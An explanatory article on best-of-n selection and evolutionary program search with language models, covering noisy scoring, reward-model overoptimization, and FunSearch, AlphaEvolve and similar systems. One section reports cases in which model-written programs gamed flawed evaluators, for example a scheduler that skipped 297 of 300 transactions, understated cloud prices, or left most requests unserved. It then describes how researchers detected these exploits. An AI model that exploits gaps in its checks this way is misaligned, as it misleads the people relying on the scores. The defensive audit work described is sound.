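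The team also tested penalties for false passes. A correct answer earned one point, a false pass lost up to eight, and an exercise with no passing program counted as zero. When a false pass lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempt. The best limit varied between models, and some benefited from many more attempts when the penalty was small. Today's models are much stronger, which raises *p* on such exercises, but users now give them harder tasks, where *p* can be as low as before.

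### Noisy scores and the breeder's equation

Graded scores mislead in a different way when they contain some luck. A program's accuracy on 100 questions, for example, depends partly on which questions happened to be in the set. Write the score as *S* = *X* + *Z*, where *X* is the attempt's true quality and *Z* is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with *X*. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

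$$h^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If *X* and *Z* both follow bell curves and the average attempt has quality μ, the expected quality of an attempt with score *s* is

$$E[X \mid S=s] = \mu + h^2\,(s-\mu)$$

The winner's score lies some distance *D* above the average score, known as the selection differential. Its expected true gain *R* is that distance times the reliability:

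$$R = h^2 D$$

Geneticists call this the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from pigs that are 10 kilograms heavier than average, and 30% of the variation in weight is heritable, the offspring will be about 3 kilograms heavier than average. The other 7 kilograms of the parents' extra weight came from feed, health and other causes that they don't pass on.

For the best of *n* attempts, *D* is the standard deviation of the scores times the factor $m_n$ from the previous section. The true gain is then $h\,\sigma_X m_n$, compared with $\sigma_X m_n$ under perfect scoring, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of true quality and *h* is the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of one half, the top-scoring of 100 attempts is about as good as the best of 16 would be with perfect scores.

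Small test sets make the loss much larger. Suppose a search tries 50 programs on 100 questions each. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the random choice of questions adds noise of 5 points, which is about right for programs with accuracy near 50%. The reliability is 9/34, or 26%. On average, the program with the highest score will score 13 points above the mean, but its true accuracy will be only 3.5 points above the mean.

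Gideoni and colleagues found losses of this size when they compared automatic ways of designing agent scaffolds, programs that arrange several calls to a model to answer one question. The searches scored scaffolds on only about 100 olympiad-style questions, counting repeats, because each evaluation typically cost between one and ten dollars. On a new set of questions, the winners' accuracy fell by more than ten points, and all of them did worse than a plain majority vote. The vote's accuracy fell by only about five points, probably because the new questions were harder. The winners were also less accurate when the team scored them ten more times on the original questions, which suggests that luck had helped them get selected.

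The team estimated that getting the standard deviation of the score down to half a point would take over 20 times the usual number of evaluations, which was too expensive to do for every candidate. They instead used an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate on a small test and then retests only the best fifth with more repetitions. This costs about half as much as giving every candidate the larger test. With the cascade, the scaffold chosen from 50 independent draws outperformed the earlier winners and did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

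The same effect has a longer history in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and choose the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the disappointment that tends to follow. Its simplest example (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*) has three options, each with a true value of zero and an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart. This still held in the corrected figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation.

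Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what was expected beforehand. With bell curves, this is the formula for $E[X \mid S=s]$ above. If all the scores are equally noisy, the adjustment keeps the same winner and only lowers its predicted performance. It can change the winner when some scores are based on more evidence than others. Suppose programs typically score around 60%, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. A program that scores 80% on ten questions then has an expected accuracy of about 66%, while one that scores 75% on a thousand questions has an expected accuracy of about 75%, so the second program becomes the winner.

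### Selecting too hard against a reward model

With noise of this kind, choosing the highest score never makes the true quality worse on average, though the gain is smaller than it looks. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a case in which more selection made the answers worse (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

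"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studied reward models, which are language models retrained to give an answer a single number that predicts whether people would prefer it. Asking people to judge tens of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. A separate language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked one, and the large model's score for that answer was treated as the true score.

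To compare different values of *n*, they measured how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from that of a single draw. Give each answer a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, according to its score among all the answers the model might write. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the winner of *n* draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the new density divided by the old, is then

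$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The divergence grows slowly because best-of-*n* can only choose among answers the model already writes, and it can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely. The formula is exact when no two answers tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. Numerical examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) show the true divergence levelling off while the formula's value keeps rising. For instance, if the top-scoring answer turns up in 5% of draws, the divergence can't exceed log 20, or about 3.0, however large *n* is.

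Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured from its level at a single draw, followed a simple curve in the square root of this divergence, *d*:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α measures how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 attempts, the best of 10,000 would have lost about a quarter of the peak gain, and the best of roughly five million would be no better than a single draw. The team fitted the curve to data from up to 1,000 attempts before running the experiment with 60,000, so the curve predicted the results at that size.

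The study attributes most of the damage to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Answers that long rarely come up in a single draw, but they often win when thousands are drawn. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed and reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but quality peaked at nearly the same divergence. The study's true score came from another model, so it leaves out errors caused by labels that differ from what people really want.

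Later experiments, which measured whether the chosen answer was correct, show that the decline can be steep. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had an open reward model choose one. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

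Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on ordinary answers to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network tends to predict badly on unfamiliar answers, so its error measures unfamiliarity, and the selector subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. On GSM8K this raised peak accuracy to 82.6% and held it at 81.1% with 512 answers. Selecting by the error alone, without the reward, was almost as good on GSM8K (80.3% at 512) and better on the other two sets. On BigBench-Hard it reached 22.1%, against 11.0% for the combination. This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding unfamiliar answers, and that this particular reward model did little to identify correct ones.

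A simpler defence is to stop sooner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, and introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best stopping point.

How far selection can safely go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show why extra training data helps so slowly. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and carry no information about any others. In their simplified model, where true scores follow a bell curve, the best that selection can do is find the top answer among those that are relevant to the prompt. If each is relevant with probability *q*, the average gain is at most

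$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores and *K* the permitted divergence. A thousand times as many comparisons raises the second limit by only about 40%. Since *K* is roughly the logarithm of *n*, the useful number of attempts grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, and going further risks overoptimization.

A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*) as training data. As predicted, the highest true gain that best-of-n reached grew very slowly with the data. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain and log *M* explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which rule is right. Growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57%. Under either logarithmic rule, buying more labels is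 an expensive way to make very large values of *n* safe.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions

A flaw in a hand-written evaluator can do even more damage than a faulty reward model, because evolutionary search builds on whatever scores well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) with independent sampling on five tasks. Each system ran 40 separate searches (seeds) per task, each lasting 200 steps with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

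One task was to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that they finished as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time). The best AdaEvolve program scored 21,277, about five times the score from independent sampling. Its schedule finished early because it included only one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297, but the evaluator still gave it full marks for validity.

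*Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, traced the fault to the validity check. The check confirmed only that no transaction appeared twice in the returned list, and nothing in the evaluator compared the list with the workload. Other programs used the same gap less blatantly. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by leaving out about 45 transactions from one workload and scheduling the other two in full. EvoX's best program scored 4,386 and ranked last, although it was the only winning program that scheduled all 300 transactions.

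Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds ended with the extreme version, so a single seed picked at random from the 40 had a 5% chance of showing it. The chance rises to 15% with three seeds and 44% with ten. The coverage formula applies to flaws as well as to solutions, so a large search will eventually find any exploit that the model has some chance of writing. The team sees this as a reason to run many seeds, since a small run would have left the benchmark's fault undiscovered.

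Selection then spread the exploit within a seed. A program that scores several times higher than every legitimate one becomes the preferred parent, and its descendants inherit the exploit. In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all versions of the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. An exploit can also win in best-of-n, but it doesn't make further exploits more likely. The exploit appeared so early that the fivefold advantage didn't change after accounting for each method's token use, which was the main purpose of the first study.

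Two other evaluators also had gaps. Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible, calculated the price from network data that the program itself submitted. A program could deliver everything but understate its costs, and the top EvoX result did this. PRISM, which schedules requests to a language-model service, gave its highest scores in 22 of 120 seeds to programs that left most of the work undone, in some cases answering only 2% of requests. The evaluators for circle packing and for the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, check the output itself, and all 120 winners on each task were valid.

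Whether exploits appear also depends on the model. When the team repeated the scheduling task with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winners they reran scheduled every transaction. Finding no exploits with one model is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

### Re-running, coverage checks and held-out tests

Oved and colleagues corrected the comparison by rerunning scheduling programs and counting how many of the 300 transactions each one placed. They went through each seed's programs in order and reran one only if its reported score beat the best score confirmed so far, which took about six runs per seed instead of 200. After the audit, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

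Re-running catches a program whose result was a fluke or whose output nobody stored, but not an error that the evaluator makes every time. On Cloudcast, running the cheating programs again reproduced the same false prices. The team found the cheating only by comparing the network data in each program with the data it had been given. A coverage check must likewise start from the task's list of transactions, requests or files, because a list that the program returns can leave out the ones it skipped.

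Checking that a schedule is complete works better during the search than after it. In three scheduling seeds, the programs near the top of the archive were all exploits, and the team had to drop those seeds from the comparison. If the evaluator had given incomplete schedules a score of zero, the search would have used those seeds' steps on real schedulers. PRISM's logs already recorded the share of requests served, so the team could exclude its bad programs without rerunning anything. The team recommends storing one such coverage figure for every candidate.

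Held-out tests, which the search never uses for selection, guard against faults that nobody thought to check for. In the first example of false passes, about half of the accepted attempts were wrong. A second checker that catches nine in ten of those raises the share of right answers to 91%, but only if it makes its mistakes on different programs from the first. A second set of tests with the same missing cases would catch almost none of them. A person reading the few finalists can serve as the second check. Brown and colleagues point out that tests judge a program only by its outputs, whereas a reader can see that it returns after the first transaction.

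The results of a held-out test also must not be used to choose programs. Stroebl and colleagues could measure false passes only because they chose programs with one set of tests and judged them with a longer one. If the search uses held-out results to decide which programs survive, the held-out test becomes part of the evaluator, and programs can survive by exploiting its gaps as well.

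## How evolutionary search with language models works

In an evolutionary search, the programs that survive selection supply the material for later ones. The user provides a task description, an evaluator and a first program, which can be as crude as a function that always returns zero. The system then repeats one cycle until the budget runs out:

```
archive = first program and its score
repeat until the budget is spent:
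    parent, examples = pick from archive
    prompt = task + examples + parent + scores
    reply  = model(prompt)
    child  = parent with the reply's changes
    result = evaluator(child)
    if child is valid:
        add child and result to archive
return the best program in archive
```

On the circle-packing task, the system might pick a parent program that lays the circles out in a grid and scores 2.541. It puts this program and its score in the prompt, along with an example program that scores only 2.52 but adjusts the radii numerically. The model replies with a change that adds the numerical adjustment to the grid program. The system runs the new program and checks that the circles don't overlap or cross the walls. If they do, it discards the program. Otherwise, it records the score, say 2.58, and adds the program to the archive.

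Many cycles of writing and testing run at once. In a typical FunSearch set-up, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used 15 copies of the model to write programs and 150 ordinary processors to test them, and no part waited for the others.

AlphaEvolve usually has the language model write edits instead of whole programs. Each edit quotes the lines to remove and gives their replacements, so the model can change a long program without rewriting all of it. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the model may edit. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) adopts the same markers. If an edit doesn't apply cleanly, the system sends the error back to the model and requests another edit.

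### Which programs become parents

A search that always builds on its best program soon makes only small changes to one idea, while a search that picks parents at random spends most of its budget on weak programs. ShinkaEvolve offers two rules in between. The first ranks programs by score and picks the one with rank $r_i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 every program has the same chance of being chosen, and at a very large α the best one is almost always chosen. With four programs and α = 1, the chances from best to worst are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

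Under the second rule, a program's chance of being chosen also depends on how often the search has already used it. Its weight is a number between 0 and 1, which rises with the score and is 0.5 for the median program, multiplied by 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of children it has had so far. A program with a median score and no children has a weight of 0.5. A top program that gets 0.9 for its score has a weight of only 0.09 after nine children, so the median program is over five times as likely to become the next parent.

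FunSearch picks programs in two stages. It first groups programs with the same score on every test input, so that a hundred near-copies of one program count as a single group. It chooses a group with the softmax formula that language models use to choose tokens, with the group's score in place of the raw token score, and then chooses a program within the group, favoring shorter ones. The temperature in the formula falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back up, so the search alternates between choosing widely and concentrating on the best groups.

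### Islands, grids and novelty filters

Even under a careful rule, the descendants of one early success can fill the archive. Most systems therefore divide it into islands, sub-populations that start from the same program and develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each of those islands with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments and ending the ones that get stuck. ShinkaEvolve instead occasionally moves programs between islands, but it leaves each island's best program in place so that the islands stay different.

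AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into the cells of a grid by traits other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example traits. In the packing task, a 40-line program that scores 2.56 would compete only with other short programs, so the search would keep it alongside a 300-line program that scores 2.62. The short program's idea might be useful later in the search.

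Using several scores can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure that mattered. It suggests this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which makes the examples in the prompts more varied.

ShinkaEvolve also has a novelty filter, which rejects near-copies before the evaluator runs them. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists, and the filter compares each new program's list with those of the others on its island. If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The filter uses extra tokens, so it makes most sense when a test run is expensive.

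### How the model produces a variant

The classical genetic algorithm needs separate operators for mutation and crossover, but a language model can do both. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) showed that if a prompt lists a few parents without any instruction, the model will add another item of the same kind, because it has learned to continue text. The paper used this method to evolve strings of 0s and 1s, sentences, equations, prompts for image generators and Python code.

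FunSearch's prompt contains two earlier versions of a function, with the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third version for the model to complete. Including two earlier versions gave better results than including one, and adding more helped little. ShinkaEvolve alternates between asking the model for small edits, complete rewrites and combinations of two programs.

Some systems evolve explanations as well as programs. EoH (2024) stores a plain-language description with each program and evolves both, according to the survey by Peran and colleagues. ReEvo (2024) asks the model to compare two programs and describe what would improve them. ShinkaEvolve regularly summarises what has worked recently and adds the resulting advice to later prompts. AlphaEvolve keeps a separate archive of instructions that the model writes for itself.

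Mixing models addresses a trade-off between quantity and quality. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. On matrix multiplication, a small model alone did worse than the mixture. ShinkaEvolve treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of the gambler in Holland's book, with one slot machine for each model. After each proposal, it credits the model that wrote it with

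$$u = e^{\max(s - s_0,\;0)} - 1$$

where *s* is the new program's score and $s_0$ is the score of its parent or of the very first program, whichever is higher. A failure earns nothing, however bad it is, and large gains earn disproportionately more than small ones. A model that gains 2 points once in ten tries earns an average of 0.64 per try. That is six times as much as a model that gains 0.1 every time, although its average gain is only twice as large. The rule suits a search for one excellent program, since poor proposals cost only the money spent on them.

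### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

Of the three best-documented systems, FunSearch relies on a huge number of short programs from a modest model, while the two later systems get more out of each proposal.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) | ShinkaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function of up to 20 lines | Marked blocks, up to hundreds of lines | Marked blocks |
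| Programs generated | About a million | Thousands | 50 to 150 in three of its tests |
| Models | One small code model | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | A pool from several companies |
| Contents of the prompt | Two earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, outputs, background material | Parent, other programs, scores, feedback, advice |
| Sources of variety | Islands, groups of equal scores | Islands, MAP-Elites | Islands, novelty filter |

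FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of rows of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different rows form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as 01, 11 and 21 do. There are nine possible rows of two digits, and the largest cap set contains four of them. With eight digits there are 6,561 possible rows. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six digits.

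The researchers wrote most of the program. This fixed part, the skeleton, goes through the rows in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version gave every row the same priority, so the skeleton took the eight-digit rows in numerical order, which yields a cap set of 256 rows. FunSearch evolved a priority function that produces 512, compared with the previous record of 496.

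Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, about 104 runs are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. The FunSearch paper estimates that a run of about two million programs on a related problem costs $800 to $1,400. If a cap-set run cost the same, one success would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000 on average. Peran and colleagues cite the 4 in 140 as part of a reproducibility crisis, and want open systems to report the distribution of their results instead of the best case. The FunSearch paper does include the full distribution for this problem. The low success rate doesn't affect whether the result is true, since a computer can check 512 rows for lines almost instantly.

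Other problems were much easier, such as online bin packing, where all ten runs beat the two standard methods. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must choose a container for each before seeing the next. The usual rule, best fit, picks the fullest container with enough room. The evolved programs picked that container only if the item would fit very tightly, and otherwise left a larger space that a later item could use. On one set of test cases with 5,000 items each, best fit used 3.98% more containers than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.68% more.

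A related problem is to find large admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into bigger ones. The researchers read one of the evolved programs and noticed that it treated groups of digit positions symmetrically. They then searched only for symmetric solutions, which made much larger cases feasible and improved the bound further. The pattern would have been far harder to see in a bare list of rows. One of the resulting sets has over 200,000 rows, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long.

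Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by running each version five times. The full system found a complete admissible set in two runs, and a version with one parent per prompt found one in a single run. Three other versions, one with a single island, one without evolution and one without the skeleton, never found one. Five runs are too few to tell whether the difference between one success and two is meaningful, but the skeleton and evolution made a large difference to the average size of the sets.

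### AlphaEvolve's results, and what has overtaken them

Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to over 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For many of these problems, it evolved search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. The final records often came from a series of programs, in which early ones made large gains from a poor start and later ones made fine adjustments.

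The most prominent result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Saving one multiplication matters because a large matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split the same way, so the saving compounds. Matrices with 4,096 rows can be split six times, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 12% compared with Strassen's method ((48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88).

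AlphaEvolve evolved a standard numerical optimiser that looks for such methods. The score depended on the fewest multiplications the optimiser reached and the share of random starts that got there. Including the share meant that a program could improve its score without setting a new record. The model's changes included random noise and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number, which made it easier to round an approximate solution to an exact one. The improved optimiser was the result of 15 successive mutations.

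The new method needs complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so it saves nothing on matrices of real numbers. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the remaining work to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings by a constant. Its method works in any number system that contains one half.

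Another of AlphaEvolve's records lasted less than a year. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the exact value is unknown, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how the record then rose to 604 on a public website where AI agents submit solutions, read one another's and discuss them. In April 2026 one agent posted an arrangement of 604 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Other agents reduced the overlap until they could round the coordinates to exact values. As the overlap shrank, the site's operators had to make the checker more precise overnight. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) gives the same sequence of records. By then the site's agents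 had also set new records in hexagon packing and two autocorrelation inequalities, areas where AlphaEvolve had set records in 2025. The site's leaderboard and discussion threads work like a shared archive, where agents can build on one another's partial results.

AlphaEvolve's engineering results came from problems with a simulator or a timing test as evaluator. Google's data centres assign jobs to machines by giving each suitable machine a score, and the evolved scoring rule is one line long:

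$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, and one with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.9. The first machine is the better choice under this rule because the job would take equal shares of its free cores and memory. The second would be left with plenty of memory but few cores, so much of that memory might go unused. Google evolved the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and then deployed it across its fleet, where it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average.

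The team also used AlphaEvolve to speed up an important part of the software that trains Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The search used only half of the collected test cases, and the team checked the final program on the other half. A third result, a simpler chip circuit, was less significant because the tools that process the design later independently made the same improvement.

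In May 2026, Google DeepMind listed newer uses of AlphaEvolve. The system cut the data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20%. In an electricity-grid planning task, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

### ShinkaEvolve and the 150 evaluations

Lange and colleagues designed ShinkaEvolve to need far fewer attempts. On the circle-packing task, it beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 evaluations. The score rose quickly as early programs began adjusting the radii, then more slowly as later ones used constrained optimisation. The best program starts from a spiral layout, improves it with a standard numerical optimiser, and then makes random changes to get past layouts the optimiser can't improve.

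In another test, ShinkaEvolve evolved agent scaffolds for competition mathematics over 75 generations. It also ran for 50 generations on programming contests, starting from strong programs that another AI system had written.

The figure of 150 counts only tested programs. It excludes the model calls for the novelty filter and summaries, as well as the numerical search inside each program, which can involve thousands of trial layouts. Needing few evaluations helps most when each one is slow or expensive, but checking a circle packing is fast and cheap.

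Later systems have improved on ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five.

### Training the model during the search

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all leave the language model unchanged. Anything learned from earlier attempts must fit into the next prompt, and the model is no better at the task after 10,000 prompts than it was at the start. An alternative is to keep training the model during the search, so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the successful ones. The model then retains some of the information that the archive would otherwise have to supply.

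Some systems train the language model during the search. Meyerson and colleagues' table of earlier systems includes EvoPrompting (2023), which searched for neural-network designs and trained its model on results from the current run. A later system by Surina and colleagues trains the model continuously with reinforcement learning. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the benefits of doing this at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. TTT-Discover (January 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single problem during the search, to find one excellent solution. Together AI groups it with AlphaEvolve among the methods that have extended what is known.

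Training the model during the search has two drawbacks. It requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models unless their owners run the search. It can also make the model's programs less varied, as training on correct answers often does. A model that learns too quickly from its first good program could lose the ability to write a different one.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

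Many parts of the cycle have a counterpart in biology:

| Biology | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|
| Genome | The text of a program |
| Body and behaviour | What the program does when it runs |
| Population | Archive |
| Environment | Evaluator |
| Mutation | A change to one parent |
| Sexual reproduction | A prompt with two or more parents |
| Isolated populations | Islands |
| Ecological niches | Cells in a MAP-Elites grid |

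Best-of-*n* is like a single generation of evolution without inheritance. The attempts vary and the evaluator selects one, but no later attempt builds on it. In refinement, each attempt is revised into a single child, which becomes the next parent.

The likeness is weakest for mutation, since a language model's changes draw on its training. FunSearch's researchers tested how much that training helped by replacing the model with random edits, such as inserting an operation or swapping one variable for another. They adjusted these by hand so that the edits could in principle rebuild some of the best known programs. After more than 50 million programs, the random version had stalled well short of the results with a language model. It still did better than the team had expected, so the skeleton and the selection produced some of the progress without a model.

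Language models can also use the details of a failure. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve put scores and test results into the prompt, so the model can respond to a specific fault, whereas natural selection passes on no information about why an organism died. This is closer to the theory, associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. FunSearch is closer to natural selection in this respect, because it discarded faulty programs and showed the model only working ones.

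In nature, whatever leaves more offspring is by definition fitter, but an evolutionary search has a designer, and the evaluator may not capture what the designer wants. That is why a program can win by skipping 297 of 300 transactions. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Holland's genetic algorithms also had a designer, so this difference from nature is older than language models.

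The last difference is that the variants stay close to what the model already tends to write. In *Evolutionary thoughts*, Jimeno Yepes and Barnard (2025) used a language model for some of the mutations in an otherwise classical genetic program that learned to sort and reverse lists. They observed that the model's mutations tended to make the population less diverse, so they reduced the share of mutations it made. Peran and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether such searches can find truly new ideas or only recombine familiar ones.

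A bias towards familiar code can help when a problem has symmetric solutions. In one admissible-set problem, fewer than 1% of the complete solutions are symmetric, yet all three FunSearch runs that found a complete solution found a symmetric one. Symmetric solutions have short programs, and both the model and the selection rule favour short programs. The same bias would be a handicap when the best solution is irregular. In that case, AlphaEvolve's developers suspect it is better to evolve a program that searches for the solution than one that constructs it directly.

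Researchers who take the comparison with evolution seriously have a technical reason. Meyerson and colleagues define a variation operator as anything that produces a child from a set of parents, usually with some randomness. The operation is called mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there are several. The definition allows an operator to use knowledge of which changes are likely to help, and the field was trying to build such operators long before language models. Romera-Paredes and colleagues place FunSearch within genetic programming, with the language model as the operator, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that "mimics natural selection".

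The other reading treats evolution as a metaphor for guided sampling, and is also best supported by Meyerson and colleagues. They connect their method to estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which fit a probability distribution to good solutions and draw new ones from it instead of splicing parents together. Given the parents 10110, 10100 and 10010, the simplest such algorithm would always start a child with 10 and end it with 0, and would make the third and fourth digits 1 two thirds of the time. A language model that reads the same three strings does something similar without an explicit calculation. On this view, the archive is a way of choosing what goes into the prompt, and each new program is a draw from the distribution that the prompt produces.

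The two readings describe the same procedure but suggest different ways to improve it. If the search works like evolution, a designer should focus on population size, islands and other ways to preserve variety. If it is guided sampling, a stronger model with a better prompt can replace much of that. FunSearch fits the evolutionary reading better, because it used a million short programs and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of programs, and its results improved with better underlying models, which fits guided sampling better.

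## When building on earlier attempts beats starting afresh

Each proposal in an evolutionary search costs more than a fresh attempt because the prompt includes earlier programs. But the search can keep what those programs do well, while best-of-*n* discards every partial success. Which method gives the better result for the same money depends mostly on how many separate improvements an ordinary first attempt needs to become a good solution.

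### The arithmetic of keeping partial gains

Suppose a good program needs *k* improvements over an ordinary one, and each program the model writes has a chance *q* of including any particular improvement. In the packing task, one improvement might be to let the circles differ in size, and another to add an optimiser that moves their centres. A fresh attempt includes all *k* improvements with probability $q^k$, so success takes $1/q^k$ fresh attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement once it appears needs an average of 1/*q* proposals for each one, or *k*/*q* in total. If *q* is 0.1, that is $10^k$ fresh attempts against 10*k* proposals.

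If a proposal costs *r* times as much as a fresh attempt, the search is cheaper when

$$\frac{r\,k}{q} < \frac{1}{q^k}$$

With *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 6, which is close to the ratio that Oved and colleagues measured, the costs are as follows:

| Improvements needed (*k*) | Fresh attempts | Proposals | Cost of the proposals, in fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
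| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 240 |

Sampling is much better for one improvement, and inheritance is better for three or more. For two, sampling is slightly ahead, but the result could go either way. A search could find its first improvement with fresh attempts, which need no archive in the prompt, and would then spend 70 instead of 120.

The crossover also depends on the model. If *q* is 0.5, sampling is cheaper for up to six improvements (64 against 72), and inheritance is cheaper from seven. If *q* is 0.01, inheritance is already cheaper at two. A stronger model can therefore make evolution less worthwhile on a given task, because it writes in one attempt what a weaker model has to build in stages.

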